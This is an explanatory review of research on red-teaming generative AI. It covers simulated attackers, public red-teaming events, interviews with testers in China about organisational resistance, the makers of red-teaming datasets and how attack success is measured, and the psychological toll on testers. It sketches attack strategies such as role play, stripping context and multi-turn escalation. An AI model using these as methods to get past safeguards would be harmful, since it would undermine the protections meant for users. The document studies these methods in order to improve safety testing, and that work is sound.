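Feffer and colleagues write that their simulations are no substitute for research with people. How well a result carries over to people probably depends on what causes it. On the largest target model, attacks succeeded 13.9% of the time when the instructions named physical harm in general and 5.3% when they named a specific, severe example. The researchers attribute this difference to the target's safeguards. A person who typed the same words would face the same safeguards, so the effect should also appear with human testers.

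The effect of definitions is harder to transfer to people. The researchers suggest that a formal definition of harm may trigger refusals. If those refusals come from the attacking model, there is no reason to expect the same of people, who might find a clear definition helpful.

The simulated attacker's first prompts also failed, so the researchers used a program to revise them repeatedly. The results therefore reflect the combined effect of the instructions and that program. The researchers found the same main patterns when they repeated the experiment with a stronger commercial model, which is evidence that the patterns hold for other models but not evidence that they hold for people.

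The simulations also held expertise constant and offered no incentives, although expertise made a difference in the fake news study and prizes seem to have redirected many of HackAPrompt's competitors. They left out other human behaviour too, such as getting bored, asking the organiser what a rule means or abandoning the task for something funnier.

Success rates may also fail to show a drawback of giving participants examples. The experts in *Don't Listen To Me* had seen more jailbreaks than the novices, and they scored higher but produced less varied prompts. If examples have that effect on people in general, an organiser who includes them might get more successes but fewer new ideas. This is only a guess, because participants were not randomly assigned to know more jailbreaks. An organiser could test it by giving half the entrants instructions with examples and half without, then comparing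 the number and variety of successful attacks.

### Public events

Some organisers invite the public because they want to know what ordinary people consider a failure. For their report, Singh and colleagues interviewed 26 people who worked in red-teaming or had taken part in events, and followed three public events. The researchers worked with the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, a nonprofit that had helped host one of the three, so they knew the events well but were not neutral observers.

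That event was the 2023 exercise at the DEF CON hacking conference. Participants, who included community college students, looked for 21 kinds of problem in models from eight developers and scored points as in a hacking contest.

The AI Democracy Projects brought in state and local election officials, academics, journalists and AI specialists. Participants put the same election question to five models at once and rated the answers for accuracy, bias, completeness and harmfulness. At the third event, in the Greenwood District of Tulsa, Oklahoma, participants both attacked models and tried out uses for them in areas of Black life. The organisers called this event "purple-teaming" because it was more collaborative than adversarial.

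A self-rating of jailbreaking knowledge would not measure election officials' expertise, which is in voting. They can recognise a wrong answer about voting, and they can find one by asking a plain question. Direct queries never worked for the fake news story, but they work here because the model does not refuse to answer.

Ordinary users also ask plain questions, and testers find it hard to anticipate which ones will produce bad responses. A practitioner whom Singh and colleagues call Paras told them, "Nobody knows how to red-team for normal users." Adversarial Nibbler, a public challenge about image generators, was one attempt to find such failures. Its organisers asked for prompts that looked safe but produced unsafe pictures, and entrants found, for example, that innocent words about the beach could lead to nudity. People told to attack the model as hard as possible would probably not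 have found this.

Events like these need people to judge the results. Emily, who works on AI safety in industry and helped to organise a public competition, defined a model failure as a case where a human would say "this shouldn't have happened". A program can check for a fixed phrase but cannot make that judgement, and people will disagree about which cases count. Emily saw this disagreement as a reason to involve the public, because she thought safety has to be defined "continuously by a broad range of people".

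These views come mostly from people who run or study red-teaming, so they are better evidence of the purpose of public events than of the experience of attending one. Singh and colleagues also object that the format lets the public evaluate only systems that companies have already built, with no direct say in those still in development. They value the events partly as education and want companies to be accountable for what participants find. The DEF CON exercise did leave a public record of the conversations that had produced harmful output, and that record became the basis of a bug bounty programme in 2024.

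## Testers inside organisations: 17 interviews in China

Volunteers at a public event can report whatever they find because nobody there controls their pay or workload, as an organisation does for its employees and contractors. *Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025) examines how that control affects testing. It draws on interviews with 17 people in China who tested generative AI (systems that produce text, images, sound or video) or were responsible for testing it.

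### Who they were

Ren and colleagues at Syracuse University in the United States recruited participants through LinkedIn, X, WeChat and Discord, then asked them to suggest others. They used the first two interviews, both with in-house testers who looked for racial and religious bias, to refine their questions. The other 15 interviews lasted between 26 and 102 minutes, with an average of 46. The paper's figures mostly cover these 15 people.

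| Where they worked | People | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Technology companies | 6 | Three were in-house testers; two engineers and a product manager had testing added to their jobs |
| Testing contractors | 2 | Attacked systems that other organisations had built |
| Government projects | 2 | One was an engineer who also tested; the other was an outside expert on risk and crisis management |
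| Universities | 5 | Did research on red teaming |

Thirteen of the 15 were in their twenties, and the oldest was 35. Two were women. More than half had been red teaming for less than a year, and nobody had done it for more than four years. Twelve worked on text models and eight on image models, so at least five did both. The researchers turned away two testers of AI in textile factories because failures there led to defective cloth rather than harm to users.

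Two coders first labelled between five and ten transcripts independently, then discussed their disagreements. The team ended up with 266 codes in 31 categories. At least a third of the interviews therefore had two independent readers, unlike any in the 2022–2023 study of hobbyists.

### A working day

One in-house tester starts his day by reading about new AI technology and possible threats. He meets colleagues to plan tests, sets up a test environment, runs simulated attacks and watches how the system responds. Afterwards he analyses the results, writes a report and sends the relevant departments a list of problems and suggested improvements.

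An engineer who tested a virtual try-on app for clothes and make-up spent much of her day monitoring data and checking performance. Her team also met daily to decide who would run simulated attacks on each part of the app. They then told their colleagues where the faults were and how to fix them.

Ren and colleagues find that testers hypothesise what could go wrong, design tests, run them and propose fixes. Not every organisation followed all four steps.

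In the first step, university researchers mostly worked alone, drawing on the literature and their own expertise. Company testers got their ideas from developers' hints, conversations with clients, aggressive users or a manager's checklist. One man at a large social media company monitored an AI that wrote comments under people's posts. He and three colleagues were each assigned part of a list of keywords, so somebody else had already done the hypothesising. They met to coordinate, but he said they discussed only the assigned words and had no broader goal to talk about.

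Testers in companies often had to negotiate the second step, because developers and clients had a say in the test plan. Some of their strategies, such as role play and removing the context from a request, resembled the hobbyists'. Three people also mentioned feeding a system huge amounts of data, which is hard to do by typing into a chat window.

The fourth step is traditionally the blue team's job. The in-house tester and the engineer both did some of it, which Ren and colleagues attribute to tight resources and to AI systems that need constant adjustment. Combining the jobs probably makes it more likely that somebody acts on a finding, because the report includes a suggested fix. But it could also discourage testers from reporting flaws they don't know how to fix.

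Contractors and in-house staff also defined the work differently. One contractor described it as "simulating adversarial hackers" to find flaws in networks or systems. The in-house tester said he evaluated users' reactions as well as the system's defences, and wasn't there just to attack or steal information. The outside expert compared red teaming to content moderation done in advance.

For a therapy chatbot, the contractors' definition would mainly cover whether an attacker could read other patients' conversations, while the in-house testers' definition would also cover whether patients find the replies upsetting. But the sample included only two contractors, so the difference may be specific to their firms. The contractors may also focus on security because clients who order a security test expect to hear about it.

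Hardly anyone based their tests on research with users. When the interviewers asked testers whom they were protecting, one named people who easily believe others, one named teenagers and one said "only consumers" of her company's platform. One contractor's firm did survey users and found that older people who got a false weather or disaster alert from an AI were unlikely to trust the technology again. The firm also recruited particularly aggressive users to work as attackers alongside its professional testers.

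### Resistance: when managers want the defenders to win

Ren and colleagues describe three ways organisations weaken red teaming. The first is organisational resistance, in which a company opposes or delays changes prompted by testers' findings.

One of the contractors, a 22-year-old, tested weather prediction software. His team got in through a back door and paused the sensors connected to the AI system. They also generated entertaining fake news about weather disasters, which the leadership at first thought might do well as social media promotion. Later the managers were furious and ordered the team to stop. "They want the blue team to win," he said. The defenders could not repair the flaw because it was in the system's architecture.

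The other contractor said that on the fifth day of a test, his boss hinted that they should let the blue team win to avoid a lot of trouble later. The red team was also often outnumbered. On one government project, six junior testers faced seventeen senior engineers.

Ren and colleagues blame much of this on timing. They report that in 11 cases testing came after the software was built, and in four it came just before release. Fixing a flaw in the architecture at that stage is expensive and delays the product, and reporting one means criticising decisions that senior people have already made. They recommend testing throughout development, when changes are cheaper and testers look less like troublemakers.

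The counts show less than they seem to, because five of the 15 people were university researchers. At least one of the 11 cases must therefore come from a researcher, who may have had no release to delay. A researcher studying a model already on sale can only test it after it has been built.

Testing late is also normal outside China, and some practitioners prefer it. Most practitioners interviewed by Singh and colleagues thought red-teaming worked best before release but after other assessments. Will Pearce, who works in cybersecurity, said these exercises "come after all the assessment work". Pravin, who works on responsible AI at a company, preferred to test late because the application's use and context are clear by then. Jasmine, an AI safety practitioner in industry, said her team tested only major releases, because fully testing every small change would be expensive and would slow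 down experiments.

These are good reasons, so a company that tests late isn't necessarily resisting criticism. But once a product is settled, it is expensive to change. A company could reduce this conflict by running a small, cheap test of the design early and a full test before release. David, an academic who audits algorithms, also wanted a stage after release, because testers who try to break a product don't show how people use it from day to day.

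Pressure from release dates doesn't seem to be specific to China either. *PersonaTeaming* (2026), which draws on practitioners' accounts, describes industry red-teaming as competing for time and attention within product release cycles.

There is less evidence that managers want the defenders to win, and it comes mainly from the two contractors. In a third, milder case, the engineer with the virtual try-on app reported a running joke that the product director and the red team were always on opposing sides. The app had at first fallen short of Apple's standards for release on the App Store, which put her team under a lot of pressure but presumably also made their findings hard for the director to ignore.

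### Mediocrity: aiming for second worst

Ren and colleagues use "organisational mediocracy" (their usual spelling) to describe a company that is willing to fix only the worst problems. It tests to satisfy the regulator, and its testers stop looking once they have checked what the regulator asks about.

The outside expert in the sample tested a chatbot that a government body was developing. He received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms, compiled by government agencies and by firms that monitor the internet and public opinion. His team wrote prompts to see whether the chatbot would produce any of the terms.

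His team had ten people. If they had divided 4,500 terms equally and written one prompt for each term, at two minutes a prompt, each person would have finished in 15 hours. Such a task is easy to plan and has a clear end, which must appeal to managers. But it only tests whether a chatbot produces certain words. It would miss a weather chatbot wrongly telling a fishing village to expect a calm night, because the reply contains no forbidden term.

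A tester at an e-commerce company said that safety violations were common in the industry, so regulators were unlikely to single out one company unless it was the worst. Her company would therefore avoid being the least compliant, but "we'll aim to be the second least". She thought the safest company would have to sacrifice its customers' experience. She also said that companies trying to catch up with the leaders thought of security as simply avoiding mistakes and keeping their users.

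This strategy depends on regulators punishing the worst company rather than every company that falls below a fixed standard. If every company adopts it, each only has to do better than one other, and standards can fall across the whole industry without any company looking unusually bad.

Some participants described better practice. When people testing a therapy chatbot showed signs of psychological distress, the company offered to meet them in person and arranged for a counsellor to follow up. Two university researchers said they reported findings directly to regulators, whereas companies mostly tried to avoid regulators' attention.

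Government keyword lists are a feature of Chinese regulation, but testers elsewhere also complain that routine checks are called red teaming. Pearce told Singh and colleagues that much of what people call AI red-teaming "is just scanning for normal things" that a company should have checked earlier. In his view, red teams are for "the stuff you haven't considered". By that standard, working through a keyword list isn't red teaming. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) also mentions researchers' concern that red teaming is sometimes more a performance than a way to reduce risk.

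Laws elsewhere could encourage the same attitude. Singh and colleagues explain that the EU's AI Act obliges developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to disclose what adversarial testing they do. This duty leaves more room for judgement than a list of words does, but developers could still settle on a minimum that few exceed, depending on how closely regulators read the disclosures.

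### Inertia: knowing the system too well

Ren and colleagues use the term "organisational inertia" to mean that a red team finds few of the existing problems because of how the organisation has set up the work. One cause is closeness to the developers. A participant explained that testers who know how the developers trained a model look for bugs that the training suggests, and end up "getting into their defense trap and being less creative".

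For example, a developer might mention over lunch that his team has spent a month training the chatbot to refuse requests for insults. The tester then spends the afternoon trying to make it produce them. She succeeds two or three times, but never tests whether the chatbot gives bad advice to a polite user.

The outside expert on the government project gave a different example. His manager told the testers to use their imagination and avoid any strategy already documented online, because the engineers would have fixed it. Ren and colleagues count this as inertia, although it sounds like a request for more creativity, because it kept testers away from known weaknesses. The manager's assumption was risky, since a strategy often still works after engineers block one wording of it, and testers can quickly check whether it does.

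Expert advisers can also narrow a test if a company relies on their views instead of users'. The therapy company asked psychologists to help guide its AI's training. The psychologists' questionnaires were sound, but patients were often confused or dissatisfied when an AI sent them, so the company had to shorten them.

The evidence for inertia is weaker than for the other two patterns because neither source was speaking as a company's in-house tester. The man who warned about closeness to developers was a university researcher, and the expert was an outsider. Knowing a system well also has advantages. Singh and colleagues point out that testers' access to a system determines which failures they can find, and someone who has seen how a model was trained can look for problems no outsider would think of.

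In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI committed to embedding independent evaluators with "employee-like" privileges and access to models before release. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) reports that tensions have already arisen over what these evaluators may publish, and that limits on their time and information raise doubts about the strength of their findings. The larger risk it describes is that evaluation on the companies' terms will come to serve mainly the companies' purposes. If Ren and colleagues are right about inertia, embedded evaluators should also become more predictable the longer they stay, so companies might benefit from replacing them regularly.

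### Automated tools: high hopes, little use

Eleven of the 15 testers had high expectations of automated red-teaming tools but didn't rely on the ones available. They described these tools as "not consistent with our needs", "low performance" and "not accurate". The man who monitored AI comments on social media said the tools misjudged some content, so people still had to review it by hand. He thought robots lack the emotional capacity to understand harmful content.

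A few people did use AI for part of the work. One contractor needed a large amount of convincing misinformation to test a system, but little of good quality was available online. He had ChatGPT rewrite each piece in several ways, and his whole team adopted the method. He said the red team then began to lead the exercises instead of the blue team. A university researcher expected tools to improve but thought that experts from many fields would first have to supply examples and principles, since a tool in a new field would otherwise have nothing to learn from.

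Poor tools are a problem outside China too. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) argues that AI red-teaming tools are largely research code that can't handle testing at the scale of a real product and is often unmaintained. It contrasts them with the mature, often free tools that conventional security testers use. Ren and colleagues don't name the tools their participants had rejected, so it's hard to tell whether these were research code, commercial products or their employers' own tools.

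Other evidence is more favourable to automation. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) cites success rates from the practice site Crucible, where automated approaches succeeded 69.5% of the time and manual ones 47.6%. Some of this gap may arise because people who can write a program to attack a model are likely to be better at attacking models in general. A practice challenge also has a definite solution, so nobody has to decide whether a reply is harmful.

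The testers in China needed help with that decision. A program can write a thousand prompts in an afternoon, but someone still has to judge the replies, and the social media tester complained about tools that did this poorly. The contractor who was happy with ChatGPT used it only to produce material. The interviews and the practice logs are therefore compatible if automation is currently better at generating attacks than at judging results.

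Testers at larger companies seem to have reached a similar compromise. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) summarises a project that red-teamed 100 generative AI products, in which automation let the testers cover more but human oversight remained indispensable. *Human Expertise for AI Red-Teaming and Scalable Evaluation*, a workshop proposal by Qian, Chandhiramowuli and colleagues (2026), describes a "core tension" between expanding red teaming and keeping human expertise and well-being at its centre.

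### How far the findings carry over

Most of the people Ren and colleagues interviewed were young and new to the work, which probably strengthened the resistance they met. A manager can more easily tell a 22-year-old contractor to stop than an experienced security specialist whose approval the company needs. Low status also helps explain the study's findings on distress and on who had to look at disturbing material.

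Junior testers also see only part of what happens to their findings. The contractor with the weather software knew that the managers were angry and had stopped the attacks, but he may not have known whether they later paid for a new architecture. Apart from one product manager, the study includes almost nobody who would have received a red team's report. A manager might have said that the team had already proved its point and that further attacks would put a working system at risk.

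The effects of Chinese regulation are harder to separate. Ren and colleagues organised their codes with the Hierarchy of Influences, a media-studies model of what shapes the content that media organisations produce. Its five levels range from the individual up to social institutions and society as a whole. The researchers focused on individual, organisational and technological influences, so their analysis has no separate level for the state. A company's decision to test only for banned words therefore appears as an organisational failing, though the company may be doing what the government asked.

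Other studies also describe organisations giving testing to people with other jobs. Singh and colleagues describe Paras, a responsible AI practitioner whose company "enrolled" him into red-teaming. They also interviewed a human rights expert who had worked under contract for many technology companies. *PersonaTeaming* notes that policy analysts, domain experts and product managers increasingly share the work with AI researchers, and that they may not know the vocabulary of attacks. Employees from technical backgrounds have the opposite problem. According to *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, most employee red teamers know little about language, culture, history, law or ethics.

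The comparison with testers elsewhere is also limited. Singh and colleagues published their report in February 2025, but the interviews they list took place between August 2023 and May 2024. They also concealed most participants' employers, so readers can't tell whether any worked at a leading AI developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic. The e-commerce tester, who didn't work for any of the market leaders, believed that companies such as Microsoft strongly emphasized security because they could afford to.

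## People who build red-teaming datasets: 22 interviews

Company testers usually write up their findings for colleagues, but some researchers publish their attacks as a red-teaming dataset, a collection of prompts or conversations meant to make a model misbehave. AdvBench, one of the most widely used, contains 520 harmful requests that anyone can download and try on a new model.

Suppose a tester finds that a bank's chatbot will reveal a customer's balance to anyone who claims to be the customer's mother. She saves the prompt, labels it "privacy", writes down what counts as a failure and adds fifty similar prompts. A year later, a stranger runs her file on another bank's chatbot and reports how often the chatbot failed. He doesn't have to invent any attacks, and he can compare his result with other people's. But he has adopted her view of what is private, probably without thinking about it.

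Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed 22 people who make or reuse such datasets to find out how they make these decisions.

### Who they were and what interested them

The researchers searched for "red teaming" on Hugging Face and Papers with Code, two websites where people shared machine-learning datasets and code. After excluding work on images, mathematics, code generation and security exploits, they had 107 candidates, which they ranked by downloads, citations and stars on the code-sharing site GitHub. They invited 76, starting from the top, and interviewed the 22 who accepted for 40 to 60 minutes each.

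Fifteen of the 22 interviewees were PhD students. The rest included research engineers, an entrepreneur and a high-school student, and everyone had a background in computer science. Only three worked in industry, though the researchers had invited 16 industry workers.

Alvarado Garcia and colleagues count twelve participants as dataset creators and ten as reusers, but the division is rough. At least two of the creators also took material from existing datasets, and one of the reusers belonged to a team that had collected its own data from an online forum.

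Ranking candidates by popularity favours datasets that suit many projects. A dataset for one insurance company's chatbot would get few downloads, if the company released it at all, so its makers had little chance of an invitation.

Several participants took up the subject because of hobbyists' attacks. One saw Reddit users sharing conversations in which ChatGPT gave detailed answers about robbery. Another found people discussing how to "tame" a humanlike chatbot and studied what they wrote. Others wanted to apply a technique they already knew or to check models against the EU's AI Act. One cared most about what happens after an attack and was looking for ways to find and fix many weaknesses at once.

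These motives do not include fun, which most of the hobbyists in 2022 gave as a reason. One participant thought that rewriting prompts, the hobbyists' main skill, "does not contribute much in terms of technology" and preferred to improve how models are trained. Academic careers probably encourage this view, since a new method is easier to publish than a clever prompt.

### Searching and detecting

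For 20 of the participants, red teaming means searching all possible prompts for ones that make a model fail. Nobody can try them all, because a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10<sup>40</sup> sequences of just ten words, though most are nonsense. A searcher therefore wants a method that finds many varied failures without too many queries.

The other two participants saw red teaming as detecting inappropriate content. One tried to make a model contradict itself, and the other studied users who tricked a chatbot into hate speech. Both knew in advance what they were looking for, so people could label examples of it. Researchers call these labels ground truth and often use the F1 score to measure how well a detector matches them.

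Suppose people label 20 of 100 replies as hateful. A detector flags 25 replies, 15 of them correctly. Its precision (the share of its flags that are correct) is 15/25 = 0.60, and its recall (the share of hateful replies that it finds) is 15/20 = 0.75. The F1 score combines the two:

F1 = 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / (0.60 + 0.75) = 0.67

The F1 score describes the detector, while the attack success rate describes the attacks. Searchers also need detectors, because a program that tries thousands of prompts has to detect when one has worked. The two conceptions therefore partly overlap.

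Alvarado Garcia and colleagues trace the difference to people's training. They link searching to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, and detecting to natural language processing. But only four of the 22 interviewees named machine learning or reinforcement learning as their field, and at least three of the searchers named natural language processing. Searching may have become the usual view regardless of what people had studied.

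### A high success rate from one trick

Searchers also talked about coverage and diversity, because a high success rate can come from repeating one successful attack.

Suppose a library's chatbot has ten rules, such as not waiving fines, not revealing who has borrowed a book and not giving away how a book ends. Two testers write 100 prompts each. The first writes 91 prompts asking it to waive a fine, changing only a minor detail of the excuse, and one prompt for each of the other nine rules. The second writes ten quite different prompts for each rule.

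| | Mostly fines | Ten prompts per rule |
|---|---|---|
| Successful prompts | 87 of 100 | 24 of 100 |
| Attack success rate | 87% | 24% |
| Rules broken at least once | 2 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Coverage | 20% | 80% |
| Success rate once the developer fixes the fines | 1% | 21% |

The first tester has a much higher success rate but has found only two weaknesses. Her dataset also makes the repair look more effective than it is. After the developer fixes the fines, her success rate drops to 1%, even though the chatbot still breaks at least seven other rules.

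In this example, coverage is the share of rules that at least one prompt broke. *AutoPI* (2026) measures coverage for prompt injection as the share of known techniques with which an attacker succeeded at least once. Diversity is how much the prompts differ from each other. *PersonaTeaming* calculates it from the words the prompts share, so 91 excuses that differ only in the animal they mention would score very low. A tester could raise that score by completely rephrasing each excuse, but she would still test only the rule about fines.

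Four participants warned about this kind of redundancy. Another found that most entries in BeaverTails, a dataset with more than 100 harmful actions, were rewordings of the same ones, and one complained that many AdvBench prompts differed only superficially. *Intent Laundering* (Golchin and Wetter, 2026) measured the problem in AdvBench and found that over 45% of its requests were nearly identical to another request in the list. By a looser standard of similarity, only about 11% were unique, compared with nearly 94% of an equally large sample of maths problems. Duplicates can distort a model's score, raising it if the model refuses the repeated request and lowering it if the model grants it.

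Researchers rarely report diversity, though. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to the interviews, reviewed 76 red-teaming papers. Of these, 66 reported attack success rates and only 11 evaluated diversity.

Success rates also depend on how many tries each request gets. If one try works with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *K* independent tries works is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*K*</sup>. With *p* = 1% and *K* = 392, this is 98%. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) takes the number 392 from a published comparison of two attacks. That comparison reported success rates of 89% for its new method and 31% for an older one, but the new method had 392 replies per request to choose from and the older one had only one, so these figures don't show whether the new method is better.

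### Where definitions of harm come from

Some participants reused a dataset because they had few to choose from, and others because they wanted a fair comparison with earlier papers that had used it. They usually adopted the original makers' categories of harm along with the prompts.

They did make some choices of their own. One participant kept mostly requests for illegal advice because he thought fake news about celebrities was less serious. A second removed 100 copyright prompts from HarmBench, another popular dataset, because he disagreed with how its makers had labelled them. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 100 of HarmBench's 400 prompts concern copyright, so he seems to have dropped the whole category. This may have been sensible, but it means that two papers reporting results on HarmBench could be based on different sets of prompts.

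Prompts reused from earlier studies are worth checking. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed ten that another study had filed under political activities prohibited by OpenAI. They judged that answering one would clearly break the company's policy, seven were borderline, and two were clearly acceptable, so a model that answers most of these prompts isn't necessarily unsafe.

People who made datasets from scratch had to choose their own categories. One participant first asked what an application was for, since an insurance company's chatbot needs different tests than other chatbots do. For a dataset about stigmas, his team collected examples from people and papers, then kept those that seemed reasonable to the team and to people living in the US. He had a language model write some prompts to cover more topics, and had people write others because he found their prompts more subtle.

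Four participants collected attacks from conversations between people and models. One organised jailbreaking competitions, one of which produced more than two million chats. Another ran sessions in Spanish and Basque and set 22 categories of harm beforehand. The participant who studied the forum discussions sorted them into six types of risk only after collecting them. Setting the categories first makes it easier to compare models but harder to notice unexpected harms. The competition organiser said that no dataset could be called representative, because people keep inventing new attacks.

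### Judging the replies

Participants often struggled to decide whether an attack had worked. A model might refuse and then answer anyway, or fail once and never again. Asked for weapon instructions, it might give fictional ones that would never work. Two participants were unsure whether printing Ed Sheeran's lyrics broke copyright. Another, who was working abroad, couldn't decide whether prompts about smoking cannabis were harmful, because the law was different in his home country.

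A model can also fail differently on the same question in different languages. One participant asked a model whether using a phone for a long time would affect eyesight. The English answer was that it would inevitably ruin the user's vision, with a sarcastic remark that going blind now would save trouble later. The Chinese answer dismissed the concern and encouraged the user to carry on. Someone who tested only in English would have missed the problem with the Chinese answer. A Korean participant explained that translating a dataset isn't enough either. "That's a good question" is a common reply in English but sounds strange in Korean. A translated test could miss more serious cultural mistakes in the same way.

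Most participants trusted people's judgement more than a program's, but only eight used people to evaluate or inspect any of the results. Most had no particular criteria for choosing evaluators. One described his evaluators as well educated and good at English, which would help them judge whether a reply was rude but not whether an answer about chemistry was correct. Programs can handle far more replies, but one participant found that language models gave the same prompt different scores on different occasions, so he used three evaluators to reduce the risk. Another participant's lab lost access to OpenAI's models because the company flagged the lab's red-teaming research as a violation of its terms.

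Wan and colleagues tested how much the choice of evaluator matters. They attacked two of Meta's models, Llama 2 and Llama 3, and had eight automatic evaluators judge the same replies. Wan also labelled 1,040 of the replies by hand. By these labels, the attack worked 4.2% of the time on Llama 2 and 5.0% on Llama 3, a difference too small to mean much. OpenAI's moderation tool gave a much higher success rate for Llama 3 than for Llama 2 (7.7% against 3.5%), while HarmBench's evaluator gave a lower one (1.9% against 4.4%). The moderation tool flagged 32 replies from Llama 3 that appear to be refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or weapons.

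Evaluators sometimes disagreed because they had different ideas of harm. Llama 3 once responded to a request for fake news with an absurd story about pirates demanding a victim's underwear. Two evaluators flagged it for violence, and two others treated it as parody.

All eight evaluators agreed on 928 of the 1,040 replies, and on 918 of these they agreed that the attack had failed. They disagreed on the other 112, which included 39 of the 48 attacks that Wan considered successful. Wan's labels are one person's judgment, and the researchers treat them only as a point of reference.

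### Single prompts and conversations

Nineteen of the 22 participants studied single prompts. The other three studied whole conversations, in which a model may grant a request that it would refuse if asked directly. The count slightly understates interest in conversations, because one of the nineteen said his team also had a paper on them.

Single prompts are much easier to turn into a test than conversations, since every model can get the same one. In a conversation, a good second message depends on the model's first reply. Messages written in advance may not fit what the model has said, but if a person or program responds to each reply, every model faces a different test. *MT-JailBench* (2026) points out the further difficulty that one method of attack may beat another only because it had more chances to search for something that worked.

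Single-prompt datasets leave out some strategies hobbyists described, such as asking for slightly more on each turn. They can also miss serious failures. In *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a Japanese test of medical safety, the median safety score fell from about 9.5 on the first turn to 5.5 on the third. Datasets of conversations exist, but *MultiBreak* (2026) describes earlier ones as either small extensions of single-prompt datasets or synthetic collections with limited coverage.

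A longer conversation can also show that a request is harmless. In *Useless but Safe?* (2026), models became more helpful after the user explained a harmless purpose, and their safety scores stayed stable. A test that stops after the first refusal can therefore make safety and usefulness seem harder to combine than they are.

### Standard tests and particular people

Alvarado Garcia and colleagues argue that the datasets leave out the situations in which people use models, the conversations they have and the people themselves. Participants tended to consider risks for a generic population, without asking how those risks might differ for children or older people. Some had worked with experts from other fields, but none had done so specifically for red teaming. The researchers recommend building scenarios around particular communities, defining harm with experts in the relevant field and judging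 whole conversations. Some projects already seek outside expertise, and Lutz and Weyl's *Red teaming with faith leaders* (2026) extends this to religious leaders, because relying on mental health professionals alone may exclude people from some cultures.

The criticism fits most of the datasets these participants described, but the way the researchers chose participants probably exaggerates how common the problem is. They looked for popular public datasets, so they were unlikely to interview someone who tests one hospital's chatbot with that hospital's patients.

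Standard tests also have practical advantages. A developer who changes a safeguard needs to know whether the new version is better than the old one, and it's hard to have the same natural conversation with both. Researchers without much money can use a public dataset instead of human evaluators, who one participant said were "really hard to recruit".

A standard test is useful for comparing models only while they still score differently on it. Stewart and colleagues examined four datasets from HELM Safety, a public comparison of models. The average pass rate on three of them was between 92% and 94%, so those datasets barely distinguished one model from another. The average on the fourth, HarmBench, was 67%, but its overall score mixed different abilities. The researchers predicted results better when they treated direct requests, requests inside a longer text and copyright requests separately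 than when they assumed one general tendency to refuse. Two models with the same score may therefore need different fixes.

A repeatable test can still be designed for a particular group of people. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Raising the Bar for Chinese Adolescent LLM Safety*, made a dataset of 715 single prompts and 100 four-turn conversations set in the lives of Chinese teenagers. Some cases were about meeting online contacts, unfamiliar groups or adults in person. In more than half of these, each of the 13 models they tested gave replies that made the risk worse, including the model with the best overall score on single prompts. A test for a generic user could easily have missed this weakness.

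No teenagers took part in these conversations. A language model drafted the scenarios, and researchers reviewed them and set every user message in advance. The dataset therefore reflects a language model's predictions and researchers' judgments about what teenagers would say. Teenagers could help write the scenarios, and researchers could still store them and run them on every new model.

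## The psychological cost of playing the attacker

Anyone who tests a chatbot by hand, for a dataset or for an employer, has to think up disturbing requests and read the replies. Content moderators, who remove harmful posts from social media, also see disturbing material all day, and researchers have linked their work to anxiety, depression and post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). Unlike moderators, testers help to produce the material they read.

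Suppose a company wants to know whether its chatbot would help a man bully a colleague. A tester has to imagine the bully, decide what he knows about his victim and ask for help in his voice, whereas a moderator would see his message after he had posted it and delete it. If the chatbot's suggestions are mild, the tester asks for crueller ones. When it writes something vicious, she has succeeded, and she has to record how she did it and how bad the result is before starting on the next case.

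Testers may have to study people before imitating them. In *AURA*, Zhang, Amores and colleagues (2024) describe a tester who read white supremacist blogs to learn how their authors talk, then went through the material with the team. Gillespie and colleagues quote another tester's proposed motto for the job: "The more sinister your imagination, the better your work."

### Why producing the material might be worse than seeing it

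In *When Testing AI Tests Us*, Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025) argue that employers should treat testers' mental health as a workplace safety issue. They cite evidence that repeated exposure to disturbing material harms content moderators, and point out that testers see such material too.

They then argue that taking part adds to the harm. Studies of US veterans found more symptoms of PTSD among those who had killed someone, even after the researchers accounted for each veteran's exposure to violence. Slaughterhouse workers also have higher rates of depression and anxiety. One explanation is moral injury, the guilt and shame that can follow when people do, witness or fail to prevent something that violates their moral beliefs.

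Playing the attacker may be stressful even though testers don't hurt anybody and know they are typing to a program. Pendse and colleagues point to a virtual-reality version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, in which participants gave a virtual woman electric shocks whenever she made a mistake in a memory test. They knew she wasn't real, but they still showed physical signs of stress. The signs were weaker but still present when she communicated only by text.

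Pendse and colleagues argue that employers have a duty to protect workers from the hazards of a job, and they compare mental health support to a firefighter's protective gear. A deadly factory fire in 1911 forced American sweatshops to improve safety, but Pendse and colleagues doubt that a public scandal will force companies to provide mental health support, because stigma and non-disclosure agreements keep testers quiet.

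The virtual shocks are the most relevant of these comparisons, especially the text-only version, since most testers work with text. But the virtual woman was a victim, while a chatbot that writes insults for a bully is more like an accomplice. Stress during an experiment is also much less serious than a lasting illness. The veterans killed real people, so their symptoms are weak evidence of how red-teaming affects testers.

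### What testers themselves report

Pendse and colleagues collected no new data from testers. Their statement that testers report guilt, nightmares and symptoms of PTSD relies mainly on *AURA* and on a newspaper essay by two people who had done the work, Evan Selinger and Brenda Leong. They also acknowledge that crowdworkers Anthropic recruited for an early exercise felt positive about it.

Gillespie and colleagues wrote in their essay that there was "little empirical research" on the psychological effects of red-teaming. They also cited *AURA* and took the motto about a sinister imagination from the same newspaper essay. All three papers seem to support each other, but they share an author, Jina Suh of Microsoft Research, and much of their direct evidence.

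In the summer of 2023, Zhang and colleagues surveyed 67 people who moderated content, labelled data or red-teamed AI systems, and interviewed 22. Only nine survey respondents and seven interviewees did any red-teaming, and most of them also did other content work. Zhang and colleagues mostly report symptoms for the whole group, so their results can't show how often red-teamers had trouble sleeping or intrusive thoughts. Nightmares and intrusive thoughts were rare in that group, averaging 2.56 on a seven-point frequency scale.

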